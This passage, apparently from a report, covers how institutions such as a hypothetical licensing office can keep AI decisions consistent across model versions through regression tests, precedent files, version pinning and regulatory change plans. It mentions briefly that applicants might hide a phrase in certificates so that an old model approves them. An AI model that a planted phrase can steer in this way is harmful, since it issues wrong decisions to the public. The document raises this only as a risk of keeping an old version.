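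The option in the last row of the table is probably the most practical for the licensing office. The office runs both versions on each application and gives an official every case on which they disagree, which is about ten files a week if the switch changes 500 decisions a year. When the only answers are approve and refuse, and the rule has a correct answer, one version must be right in each of these cases, so a careful official can prevent the new errors and keep the corrections. After the office retires the old version, it has only signs of uncertainty in the new one, such as an answer that varies between runs. Sheng and Lu's results on MMLU-Pro suggest that these would be a weak guide.

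### Preserving the old model's errors

A new model trained to agree with the old one may also learn the old model's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues noticed this when they tried simply imitating the old model. Their penalty avoids the problem by applying only where the old model was right, but this requires knowing the correct answers, which an institution may not have.

Jiang and colleagues found, however, that imitating the old model even where it was wrong worked better. *Launch and Iterate*, an earlier paper by Milani Fard, Cormier and colleagues, proposed using the old model's outputs only for cases it got right. On the income data, that method left churn at 6.6%, while full distillation left it at 4.4% with no loss of accuracy. A likely reason is that an answer key records only one answer per case, while the old model's probabilities also show which cases were close. If the old model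 gave refusal 51% and approval 49% for an applicant who deserved a permit, its answer was wrong, but the near-even probabilities were still useful information.

Equal overall accuracy doesn't show which people the remaining errors affect. If the old model was unfair to applicants with foreign certificates, a new one could inherit that unfairness and offset it by being more accurate for other applicants. Echterhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their adapter could pass on biases and that they didn't check for this.

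They also defend consistency in mistakes, on the ground that people learn to work around them. An adviser who knows that the licensing office's model overlooks certificates in other languages will attach a translation. But this helps only people who deal with the office often or can pay someone who does. Someone who applies once, without advice, gains nothing from being refused for the same bad reason as last year's applicants.

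Regression testing can also preserve old errors. If the office treats its old decisions as the right answers, a new version that stops wrongly refusing foreign certificates will fail the test. Reviewers therefore have to decide afresh the cases where the two versions differ. For the same reason, the office should compare approval rates between groups under the new version, as well as each group's rate with its own past rate.

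Errors that both versions make never appear as changes. In the switch from 90% to 91% accuracy that corrects 300 decisions and spoils 200, both versions are wrong about another 700 applications, which is more than the 500 decisions that change. If officials also read 100 unchanged decisions chosen at random, they should find about seven of these errors. Whenever such a review or an appeal overturns a past decision, the office should correct the answer in the frozen file so that the next version has to match the corrected answer.

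## Using past decisions as precedents for successive models

A regression test shows where two versions differ but doesn't make them agree, and few institutions can train their own models. An institution that only writes prompts can borrow a method from courts by giving each new version a file of past decisions and requiring it to follow them or explain why they don't apply. The licensing office's reading of "relevant experience" would then be recorded in a file that the office owns and can keep using after any model is retired.

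### How a precedent file works

For each decision, the office records the facts, the outcome and the reason. The entry for the March engineer might say that she had worked on boilers in houses and at sea, and that she was approved because work on any boiler counts toward the two years. Without the reason, a later version of the model would have no record of whether her work at sea counted or whether she was approved because of something else in her file.

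When a new application arrives, the system looks for similar cases. Lawyers do this with specialized indexes, which a small office won't have. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) uses embeddings instead. An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so software can find the past cases closest to the new one. A person or a language model then decides whether each retrieved case is a precedent or should be set aside because it differs in some critical respect, which lawyers call "distinguishing" the case. The final decision follows from the outcomes of the remaining cases.

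The office should log which cases the system retrieved, which it followed and which it distinguished. If the new version refuses the shipmate, the log will show whether the search missed the engineer's file or the model received the file but didn't follow it. If the search missed it, the fault is in the search software; otherwise, it is in the model or its prompt.

### Horty's reason model

The philosopher John Horty developed a logic for deciding when a precedent applies. It describes each case by its factors, which are facts that favor one side or the other. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) describes the simpler of his two accounts, the result model. In this model, a past decision settles a new case if the new case has every factor that favored the past winner and no additional factor favoring the other side. The new case is then at least as strong for the winning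 side as the old one was.

Horty's reason model also uses the reason given for the past decision. Suppose the decision rested on a set of factors R. It then implies that R outweighs everything on the losing side of that case. If L is the set of all the losing side's factors, W any set of factors for the losing side, and Z any set for the winning side, the decision ranks W below Z when

$$W\subseteq L\quad\text{and}\quad R\subseteq Z$$

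A later decision is allowed only if its own ranking doesn't contradict one already in the file.

Suppose the licensing office's file holds two decisions:

| Past case | For a permit | Against | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Two years in total, safety certificate | Some work at sea | Approve | Two years in total |
| April | Two years in total, safety certificate | Long break from the trade | Refuse | Long break |

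One of the three people who then apply to the new version has two years of experience in total, some of it at sea, but no safety certificate. To refuse her because of the work at sea, the new version would have to rank that factor above two years of total experience. The March decision ranks them the other way, so the new version must approve her. The result model would leave her case open because she lacks the certificate that the March engineer had, so recording the reason lets one decision settle more cases.

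Another applicant has two years in total and a certificate, but also some work at sea and a long break. The April decision ranks a long break above both of his favorable factors, so the version must refuse him. The March decision doesn't help him, because the engineer in that case had not taken a long break.

The last applicant has two years of work in total, some of it at sea, and no reference from an employer. Neither past case involved a missing reference, so the file doesn't settle this one. The version can approve, or refuse because of the missing reference, with or without the work at sea as a further reason. It cannot refuse because of the work at sea alone. Either way, the office can add the decision to the file, where it will constrain the next version.

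How broadly the reason for a decision is written affects which later cases it covers. If the March entry had given "two years in total and a safety certificate" as the reason, the applicant without a certificate would have had no precedent to rely on.

### When precedents conflict

Horty assumes in his models that the decisions in the file don't contradict each other, but the licensing office's decisions on the engineer and the shipmate already do. Di Florio and colleagues drop this assumption and add to each case the court that decided it and the date. Decisions of higher courts bind lower ones, and some courts are also bound by their own decisions. A decision stops binding once a court with the power to overrule it does so. A court may also disregard one of its own decisions if it made that decision *per incuriam*, in ignorance of a precedent that should have controlled it. If the remaining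 precedents still conflict, the latest decision of the highest court prevails.

The running example is based on the English courts. The Supreme Court rules for a plaintiff and later overrules itself. The Court of Appeal then rules for a plaintiff despite the new ruling, and in a later case rules for the defendant. A High Court judge with a new case now faces two conflicting Court of Appeal decisions. The judge cannot disregard the first, mistaken decision, because it comes from a higher court, but the later one prevails and the defendant wins.

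The licensing office could treat its model versions as a single court that must follow its own decisions and can't overrule them. The refusal of the shipmate would then be *per incuriam* (made in disregard of a binding precedent). It wouldn't bind later versions, and the next applicant with his record would get a permit. If the office instead followed its most recent decision, one departure from precedent by a new version would bind every version after it.

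The rule can fail when two conflicting decisions are simultaneous. Di Florio and colleagues count decisions from the same day or week as simultaneous if the reasons for one might not have been available to the court making the other. An office with 10,000 applications a year decides about 40 each working day, so it would have to add binding decisions to the file immediately or have an official settle such conflicts.

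### Evidence that models follow precedents

In work first released in 2023, Chen and Zhang compared precedents with written rules on two tasks. In one, people or a language model decided whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities. In the other, they rated the toxicity of social media posts from one to five from the viewpoint of either people who had only seen toxic content or people who had also been its targets. Chen and Zhang used a tenth of each dataset as precedents and another tenth as test cases. For each test case, the decision-maker received either the written guidelines or the fifteen most similar precedents. Thirty-five Reddit users and 60 paid online workers took part.

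The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with precedents than with written rules.

| Group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, seen but not targeted | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Toxicity, seen and targeted | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| Reddit's Coronavirus community | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| Reddit's Games community | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| Reddit's AmItheAsshole community | +3.3 | +10.6 |

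Only the differences in the last row could easily be due to chance.

Making the precedents binding mattered more than showing them. After choosing which past cases applied, the human participants also gave their own verdict, which could differ from the outcome of those cases. In four of the five groups, these free verdicts were not detectably more accurate than decisions made with the written rules. AmItheAsshole was again the exception, where free verdicts were 20 points more accurate. Chen and Zhang couldn't run this comparison on the language model because the prompt had no room for all the precedents at once, though current models accept far longer prompts.

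A decision counted as "accurate" if it matched other decisions from the community or group that had supplied the precedents. That is close to what the licensing office wants when carrying an old version's approach over to a new one, but it doesn't show that the decisions were right. Accuracy leveled off at about three retrieved cases for one group and was still rising at ten for another, so an office would have to test how many precedents it needs using its own files.

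Posner and Saran tested a weaker use of precedent, in which the model received one earlier ruling that it was free to reject. They repeated an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges. The judges considered an appeal that depended on whether someone who aids an army can be convicted only if they directed the aid specifically toward its crimes. Half the judges received a real ruling that this was required, which favored overturning the conviction, and the other half received a real ruling that it was not. The experimenters also varied whether the defendant was remorseful or defiant, which was legally irrelevant.

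GPT-4o decided each of the four combinations of precedent and defendant's attitude 25 times. It upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the precedent favored upholding it, and in about 38 of 50 when the precedent favored reversal. The precedent changed roughly one decision in five. The defendant's attitude affected the human judges' decisions, but the precedent had no detectable effect on them. Law students, like GPT-4o, followed the precedent.

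The influence of the precedent depended on the prompt. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to predict the votes of 25 judges, it always predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold, whichever precedent it received. When they asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar, the precedent mattered more than in the original experiment. An office that rewrites its prompt for a new model version could unintentionally change how much weight its precedents carry.

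Posner and Saran then ran the experiment fourteen more times, with GPT-4o at other temperatures and with six other models. In thirteen of these runs, the precedent had a detectable effect in the expected direction. The exception was GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0.7, which tended to decide against the precedent, though it followed the precedent at 1.0. GPT-4.1 received the full documents and GPT-4o only summaries, so the change of version may not explain the difference between them.

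Neither study tests whether successive versions of a model agree more when they receive the same precedents. The closest comparison is between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which both received the full documents and followed precedent. The older model's rate of upholding the conviction differed from the human judges' by an average of 50 percentage points, and the newer model's by 58 to 60, so the two models must have differed from each other by at least about eight points on average. Every run included a precedent, so the results can't show whether the models would have differed more without one.

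A precedent doesn't guarantee the same outcome even from a single model. When Posner and Saran later reran GPT-4o with the same random seeds, which are meant to make its output repeatable, 24 of the 100 decisions changed.

The licensing office could run the missing test before it retires the old version. It would have both versions decide the same applications several times, with and without the precedent file, leaving out any application already in the file. If churn fell from 5% without precedents to 2% with them, the file would have removed three-fifths of the disagreement. Churn could also rise if the old version responds to precedents and the new one doesn't. In the study described at the start, retrieved past cases shifted approvals in only four of the seven models.

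### Combining cases with principles

A precedent file works alongside written rules, and Caputo (2026) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that each needs the other. Caputo compares AI models to judges because both extend patterns from past material to new situations, and both need further guidance when several ways of doing so fit equally well. Legal theorists disagree about where judges should find that guidance. Ronald Dworkin held that judges should choose the interpretation that fits past decisions and gives the law its best moral justification. Cass Sunstein emphasized analogy from one case to the next, which lets people agree on an outcome while disagreeing about the deeper principle.

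Caputo compares Dworkin's theory to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, and Sunstein's to shaping models with decided cases, including in Chen and Zhang's work. How a model applies a principle such as "be fair" depends on what it absorbed in training, which can differ between versions. Cases make the principle more definite but leave open which similarities count, so Caputo concludes that nobody can fully predict how a model will apply past cases to a new one. Caputo proposes attaching decided cases to each principle and letting the public deliberate about both, but says the idea still needs experiments.

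The licensing office could keep the March decision under the words "relevant experience" and add a principle, such as that work counts if it involves the same safety risks as domestic heating. An applicant who had worked on factory boilers could then rely on that principle as well as a loose resemblance to the March case.

Sunstein's theory helps explain a drawback of writing down such a principle. Three officials may agree that the engineer deserved her permit but disagree about why. If they record only the facts and the outcome, they preserve their agreement, but the decision binds only in cases at least as strong as hers, as in Horty's result model. A broader reason would guide the next version of the model better, but the officials would first have to settle their disagreement.

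### Who may make a decision binding

If every decision by a model became a precedent, the first decision on a question would bind all later ones, even if the model had misread the file. US federal agencies usually treat only some of their decisions as precedents. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, adopted advice on precedent in December 2022, following a report by Christopher Walker, Melissa Wasserman and Matthew Wiener. The advice, published in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2023), defines a precedential decision as one that an agency's adjudicators must follow unless they can distinguish it or until the agency overrules it. Such decisions usually come from an agency's head or its appeal body, and rarely from the officials who hear cases first.

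The Conference suggests giving precedential status to decisions that answer a new question, clear up confusion or resolve a conflict between earlier decisions. It also says agencies should consider whether their decisions mostly apply settled rules to particular facts, and whether they issue too many decisions for adjudicators to know which ones are binding. Both considerations suggest that most of the licensing office's 10,000 decisions a year should not bind later ones. A model could propose a precedent, but an official would review the case and write the reason before the precedent entered the file.

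When an agency rejects a precedent, the Conference wants it to overrule the decision expressly, explain why, mark the decision as overruled on its website, and update its manuals. An office that uses AI would also have to change the file its software searches, or the next version would keep retrieving the old decision. US freedom of information law generally forbids federal agencies to rely on a precedent against a private party unless they have indexed it and posted it online, so a federal agency couldn't safely keep its precedents hidden in a prompt.

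Binding decisions can conflict with each other, as happened recently at the US Patent and Trademark Office. Companies that challenge a patent there must name everyone with a real interest in the challenge. In September 2025, the office's director, John Squires, withdrew the precedential status of a 2020 decision that had relaxed this requirement. In October, he made a stricter decision from 2015 binding, partly out of concern about challengers backed by foreign states. According to IPWatchdog's *USPTO De-Designates Two PTAB Decisions on RPIs in Light of Corning Optical* (2026), two precedents from 2019 that conflicted with the 2015 decision remained binding until February 2026.

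The office had contradictory precedents for about three months. Software that followed the latest decision would have chosen the 2019 rule, although the director had just endorsed the 2015 one. A precedent file therefore needs both the date of each decision and the date it became binding. The USPTO's published list gives both dates for its recent designations. Anyone can use an anonymous form to nominate a decision to gain or lose binding status.

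The person who chooses the model should not be the only one choosing the precedents, because they could pick decisions that favor the result they want. USPTO's *Addendum to Standard Operating Procedure 2 (Rev. 11)* (2025) provides for an advisory committee of five people from different parts of the office and excludes members of the panel that decided the case under review. AI providers are also poorly placed to choose precedents. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) argues that principles written by a private AI company lack democratic legitimacy because the public has no say in them. A provider that trained its own selection of precedents into a model would invite the same objection.

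### Frozen law and repeated errors

Binding each new model to old decisions could stop the law from developing. *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (2019) argues that translating rules and procedures into algorithms makes them more permanent. Common law already changes slowly, and making it more permanent could leave it stagnant and weaken courts' legitimacy.

A separate precedent file is easier to change than a trained model. If the licensing office decides that work at sea should no longer count, it can overrule the March decision in one dated entry, and the change applies to the next application. Noticing that a precedent needs to change is harder. In court, the losing side's lawyer can argue for overruling it, but someone who wants a permit may have no lawyer. The office could have each new version decide a sample of applications without the precedents and send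 the disagreements to an official. If capable new versions keep disagreeing with the same precedent, the office should probably reconsider it. Even Perry's argument for following earlier decisions does not apply when a later decision-maker is more likely to be right.

Precedents also repeat errors. Suppose 50 precedents each control 100 applications a year, and five are wrong. The office will make 500 wrong decisions a year. A model that worked without precedents and erred 10% of the time would also make 500, but its errors might be scattered, whereas a wrong precedent harms everyone in the same position every year.

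However, concentrated errors are easier to find and correct. Officials who reviewed the 50 precedents could find the source of all 500 wrong decisions, while finding scattered errors would mean rereading thousands of files. Once they overruled a precedent, they could use the log to find every applicant whose decision had relied on it. This works only if officials review the precedents and the office keeps the log when it replaces the model.

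### Different readings of the same precedent

Schauer's point about likeness leads to a more basic objection, that each new version has to decide for itself which precedents apply. The two Claude versions in the Kleros experiment were inconsistent with each other despite having identical instructions, so giving successive versions identical precedents might not keep them consistent either.

The office can reduce this risk by giving the model less to interpret. Officials would define a fixed list of factors and record which ones were present in each precedent. The model would answer narrow questions about a new application, such as whether any of the work took place on a vessel. Ordinary software would then apply Horty's rules to the answers to determine whether the precedents settle the case. Narrow questions should also make the answers more consistent, as the results of *JudgeSense* suggest.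 In a regression test, the office could compare two versions of the model answer by answer to see where they differ.

The search for similar cases needs its own test. The embeddings it uses also come from a model, and if the office replaces that model, the fifteen nearest cases may change. An applicant could lose the benefit of a precedent because the software never retrieved it. If the office has only a few dozen precedents, it could avoid this problem by checking all of them each time.

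A fixed list of factors can't anticipate everything, so some cases will raise new ones. But Horty's logic lets a decision-maker distinguish a precedent by citing any opposing factor that was absent from it, so a version inclined to refuse could cite an undated letter or a missing middle name. The office should require an official to approve each new factor, and should count how often each version distinguishes the precedents it retrieves. If the old version distinguished one in ten and the new one distinguishes four in ten, the office should find out why before it switches, even if the approval rate has barely changed.

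## Version pinning and model retirement in deployed software

The licensing office needs its old model version to stay the same while it tests the new one and writes its precedents. With version pinning, the office's software keeps calling one named snapshot, so the office uses the same weights for applicants in March and in May. But the provider decides when the snapshot stops working, and other parts of the system can change before then.

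### What can change under a pinned name

The office makes some of these changes itself. If its software retrieves past decisions for comparison, a new entry in the precedent file can change the model's input. The pinned version could then receive identical applications in March and May with different precedents attached. To keep the whole system constant, the office would have to store the snapshot's name, the prompt, the settings and a dated copy of the precedent file.

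An office should keep its prompt and test cases on its own computers, because providers retire tools as well as models. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for the prompts that customers store with it and for Evals, its service for testing models. An office that kept its prompt and test cases only with OpenAI would have had six months to move them.

Changes on the provider's side are harder to notice. In May 2026, Google Cloud announced in its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* upgrades to two preview image models, which kept their names. A company that resells access to a model can also substitute a different one. In *does vercel actually have gemini-3-pro access, or is it counterfeit?*, James asked the hosting company Vercel about a model whose benchmark results looked wrong. Vercel replied that it had rerouted requests for Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro to keep customers'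 applications running.

The office could detect such changes by running the same few dozen applications through the pinned version every week. If the answers shift by more than they usually vary from run to run, something has changed under the same version name.

### How much notice providers give

The table shows what the three largest US providers promise as of December 2026, and how much notice they gave in some recent cases.

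| Provider | Promised notice | Recent examples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialized variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5: 6 months; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: 92 days |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61 days; Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days |
| Google (Gemini API) | An earliest possible date for stable models, 2 weeks for previews | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days; Gemini 4 Argon: 14 days |

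OpenAI's deprecation page doesn't explain why GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which it will shut down on 14 January 2027, got only half the usual notice.

In 2025, Anthropic gave six months' notice before retiring some models, but each retirement date it has announced since December 2025 came with only 60 to 62 days' notice. It also publishes a tentative date before which it won't retire a model, usually a year after release. Two months is a short time to test a replacement, and the replacement may be new. Anthropic recommends replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which came out two days before the retirement notice.

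A customer who buys a model through another company's cloud may face different retirement dates. Amazon and Google set their own schedules for the Claude models they operate, and Anthropic tells cloud customers to check the dates instead of waiting for an email. Dates can also differ within one company. In a post on Google's forum, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a user reported finding no shutdown date for that model on one Google service and 20 October 2026 on another.

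Requests to a retired Claude model fail, whereas Google has begun sending requests for some of its retired models to a newer model. On 8 October 2026, Google announced that requests for gemini-3.7-flash, released 56 days earlier, now went to gemini-3.8-flash. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's changelog, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to gemini-3.8-flash since 1 December, and requests for Gemini 4 Argon will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December.

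For a licensing office, having requests for a retired model version rerouted to another version is worse than getting an error message. An error stops decisions until somebody fixes the software, while rerouting lets a version the office has never tested decide applications under the old version's name. The office would need to log which version answered each request, if the provider reports it, and stop issuing decisions when the version changes.

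Google Cloud, Google's service for businesses, announces a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, and requests to a retired model typically return an error rather than being rerouted. On 16 November, it still listed gemini-3.7-flash as supported, more than five weeks after the Gemini API had started rerouting requests for that model, so an office that had pinned the model through Google Cloud could have kept it for longer.

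### What open-source developers do when a model retires

Institutions rarely publish how they handle model retirements, but open-source developers leave a public record. For *When the Model Retires*, Hyungjin Lukas Kim searched the code-sharing site GitHub for commits (saved changes to a program) that mentioned a retired model. The search covered 2024 to September 2026 and found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects. Kim matched 5,139 of them to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Of these, 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down, so Kim could check whether the developers had switched in time.

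Most migrations came after the retired model was shut down. In the raw data, 72% of the matched commits were made after the shutdown date. Two people read 300 of the matched commits and agreed that only 62% were real migrations away from the retired model. False matches were more common before shutdown than after, so correcting for them raises the late share to an estimated 82% (95% confidence interval 79% to 84%).

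Among the real migrations that came late, the readers classed 40% as repairs to software in use, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14% as tidying up lists of models. On those figures, about a third of all migrations were late repairs, so it doesn't follow that four in five applications broke. Only 27% of the late changes, including repairs, came within a month of the shutdown.

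Developers seemed to migrate on time more often when they had more notice. After Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, 89% of migrations were late. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, an interface for building AI assistants, and 13% were late. Kim's estimate from all the OpenAI and Anthropic retirements implies that doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late migration by about 60%, which would lower a late share of 89% to about 76%.

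The link is less clear when one looks at separate retirements. These shares come before the correction for false matches:

| What retired | Notice (days) | Late migrations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

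Much of the pattern depends on the Assistants API. Across the other eleven retirements that Kim lists with known notice periods, the rank correlation between notice and lateness is only about −0.3, where −1 would mean that longer notice always went with fewer late migrations. Leaving the Assistants API also requires developers to rewrite code instead of changing a model name, which may have encouraged them to plan ahead.

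The 13% is probably too low as well. The Assistants API shut down on 26 August 2026 and Kim's search ended in September, so the search could include only about a month of late migrations. If the rest happen as slowly as they did for other retirements, the late share will end up at around 35%, still far below 89%.

In 14 of the 180 real migrations, or 8%, the program had hidden the failure, for example by returning an empty result or switching to a demonstration mode. One application that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. The licensing office's software could also hide a failure if it treated a missing answer as a refusal.

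Few developers appear to have tested the replacement model. Only 4.5% of the matched commit messages mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, though 11% of the code changes added a line that checked or evaluated something. Projects also didn't seem to migrate on time more often with experience. Among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of migrations were late the first time and 73% afterward, although the later fixes came sooner.

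These projects are a loose guide to how a court or benefit office would behave, because many open-source projects have no paying users and nobody has a legal duty to keep them running. Kim also couldn't see developers who switched without naming the old model, or those who abandoned their projects. An institution with a support contract and a technical team would probably switch in time more often, but it could still skip the testing.

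OpenAI now lets software look up a model's shutdown date automatically, so the office could easily have its system check every day and alert an official as soon as a date appears. The office should also keep the model's name in a settings file, because developers had to edit the program itself in 94% of the migrations.

### Two methods for moving to a new model

Two companies have described how they replaced a model that their products depended on. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) comes from Tursio, which sells software that turns business questions into database queries. Tursio built the software on GPT-4-32k in 2023. OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would retire that model, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview. OpenAI then gave only three months' notice that it would retire GPT-4.5-preview, and Tursio settled on GPT-4.1.

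With the old prompts, the software passed all its tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and inferred less. For example, when a question asked about a trend "over time", it failed to sort the results by date. To deal with such failures, Tripathi and colleagues developed a method with five steps:

1. Run a set of 110 questions, drawn from customers' real use and graded by difficulty, on the new model.
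2. Rewrite the prompts for the tasks that fail.
3. Use the provider's prompting guide to decide how to rewrite them.
4. Repeat until every question passes.
5. Run the older regression tests, and if any fail, add questions to the set and start again.

After some prompts grew from a few lines to a page, GPT-4.1 passed every test. The first migration took a couple of months, about as long as Anthropic's minimum notice for retiring a model, but the method later reduced migration time to a couple of weeks.

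Tripathi and colleagues kept rewriting the prompts until the tests passed, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. They don't report a score on questions that played no part in the rewriting. The licensing office could avoid this problem by setting aside a third of its test cases and running them only once, at the end. It could also make its prompts more explicit, as Tripathi and colleagues did. If its old prompt never mentioned work at sea because the old model version counted it anyway, a more literal version might not count it.

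The second method comes from Casey and colleagues, who work at Verint, a company that sells customer-service software. They had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in the question-answering system described earlier. Their method chooses between models as well as adapting the prompt:

1. List the models that pass the company's checks on risk and cost.
2. Drop any that can't produce answers in the required format.
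3. Count how often each model says it doesn't know, and estimate how often it is correct.
4. Drop any that are slower than the old model, decline more often or are less often correct.
5. Check the style of the answers and adjust the prompt if necessary.
6. Choose models that together cover every region the company serves.

The estimate in the third step corrects for mistakes by the automated scorer, a language model that marks each answer right or wrong. People graded a sample of answers to find out how often the scorer accepts right answers (T) and wrong ones (F). If the scorer accepts a share s of a model's answers, the share that are really correct is about

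$$c=\frac{s-F}{T-F}$$

On Verint's own test questions, the best scorer accepted about 90% of right answers and 38% of wrong ones. If it passed 75% of one model's answers and 85% of another's, the true shares of right answers would be about 71% and 90%, a gap of about 19 points rather than 10. Casey and colleagues calculate how uncertain the result is, since people had graded only 55 answers from this set.

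Eleven models reached the second step, and five of them reached the last. Verint chose the open-weight model Qwen3-32B for most work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite where customers need to process files. Verint estimates that Qwen3-32B was correct on the company's own questions about ten percentage points more often than Claude 3 Haiku, with a 90% interval from 4 to 16 points.

Unlike Tursio, Verint gained little from rewriting its prompt. Its old prompt worked well on Nova 2 Lite, and neither manual nor automatic changes clearly improved on it. An office should therefore test its existing prompt before spending weeks on a new one.

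Neither method measures churn. Verint compared each model's overall accuracy, which suits a company that wants better answers. The licensing office, however, would need to add the case-by-case comparison from its regression test to the fourth step.

A vendor can also retire the model used as the scorer. Casey and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic withdrew from its own platform in June 2026. Anyone who replaces a scorer has to measure the new one's error rates, but can reuse the answers that people graded to do so.

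### Keeping a model after its retirement date

An institution that wants to choose when it switches models can run an open-weight model on its own computers, because no provider can withdraw a file the institution already holds. The institution would have to pay for hardware and for staff to maintain it, and should test again whenever it updates the hardware or the software that runs the model. Renting the same model from a cloud company gives less protection. DigitalOcean, for example, deactivates models on its platform when its notice period ends, and later requests return an error.

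Customers of commercial models can try to negotiate for more time. OpenAI says that developers may in some cases be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. It has also given organizations more time than individuals. When it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it let business, enterprise and education customers keep the model in their custom assistants until 3 April 2026. Google sometimes postpones a retirement date for everyone, as it did in September 2026, when Google Cloud moved the retirement of one image model from October 2026 to March 2027.

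An office shouldn't rely on a vendor extending a model's availability unless its contract includes a date. On 18 September 2026, Google told users that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice. It deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash 45 days later. Gemini 2.5 Pro had still remained available past June 2026, the earliest possible retirement date given in *Gemini 弃用*, a December 2025 version of Google's deprecation page.

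A ministry could also ask for a model's weights to be held in escrow. In ordinary software escrow, a supplier leaves a copy of its code with a third party, which gives it to the customer in agreed circumstances, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. For a model, those circumstances could include its retirement. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions escrow on its deprecation page, and a provider would probably be reluctant to let valuable weights leave its control. The customer would also need the software and hardware to run the model.

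Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models for the long term, so it may be possible to run them again. It hopes to make past models publicly available "at some point", but has not promised to do so or set a date. A licensing office that needed a retired model next month, to keep deciding permits or to reexamine one, could not count on getting it.

### What it costs to stay on an old version

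Institutions can keep an old method for a long time, as some lenders did by using one credit score for decades. Xu and Wu's mathematical results suggest that skipping versions can also spare applicants some reversals.

The main drawback of keeping an old version is lost accuracy. Suppose the licensing office keeps a version that decides 90% of its 10,000 yearly applications correctly, while new releases would have raised this to 91%, 92% and 93% over the next three years. Keeping the old version would lead to 100 extra wrong decisions in the first year, 200 in the second and 300 in the third. For Verint, the estimated gain from a single switch was about ten points. But new versions don't always do better on an institution's own cases, so the office can't know how much accuracy it loses by staying unless it keeps testing them.

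An old version also keeps its flaws. If applicants discover that hiding a certain phrase in a certificate makes the model approve them, the trick may keep working for as long as the office keeps that version. The office could screen documents for the phrase, but people would look for others. Providers also give older models less attention. Anthropic no longer updates models at the "legacy" stage, which comes before deprecation, and has advised customers to move to active models for the best support and reliability.

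Finally, an old model's training covers the law only up to the date the training ended. If a new safety regulation takes effect a year later, the pinned version can't apply it unless the office puts the text in the prompt or in the documents its software retrieves. Even then, the model may partly follow the old rule from its training. Each time the law changes, the office should therefore test the pinned version on cases that come out differently under the old and new rules, even if it has no plans to replace the model.

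## Laws and official guidance on changing a decision system

An institution that has tested a new model version may still need permission to switch to it, or may have to explain the switch afterward. Several laws and official guidelines impose such duties. Depending on the rule, the duty may apply when the system's design changes, when its accuracy changes or when the decisions people receive change. An update that changes many decisions but leaves accuracy the same could therefore fall under one rule and not another.

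Suppose the old and new versions of the licensing office's system each decide 9,000 of 10,000 applications correctly, but their decisions differ on 1,000. The new version corrects 500 of the old version's errors and makes 500 new ones. Where they differ, each is equally likely to be right, so Perry's argument supports keeping the old answers if fairness has any weight.

In a balanced update, 500 applicants gain a permit and 500 lose one, while in a stricter update, all 1,000 affected applicants lose one. The table assumes that 7,000 applicants deserve a permit and that half of the old version's errors were wrongful refusals.

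| | Old version | Balanced update | Stricter update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Changed decisions | – | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approvals | 7,000 | 7,000 | 6,000 |
| Deserving applicants approved | 92.9% | 92.9% | 85.7% |
| Undeserving applicants refused | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100% |

### Change control plans for medical AI

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing it in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A company that retrained its AI model every few months might have to apply each time. Since the law changed in December 2022, the company can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, a change that follows an approved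 plan needs no supplemental application.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

- a description of modifications, which lists each planned change and the performance the company expects from it;
- a modification protocol, which explains how the company will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with the pass marks fixed in advance;
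- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together.

The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that the exemption covers only changes made exactly as the plan prescribes. The guidance isn't binding, but a company that departs from its authorized plan is generally selling its device illegally.

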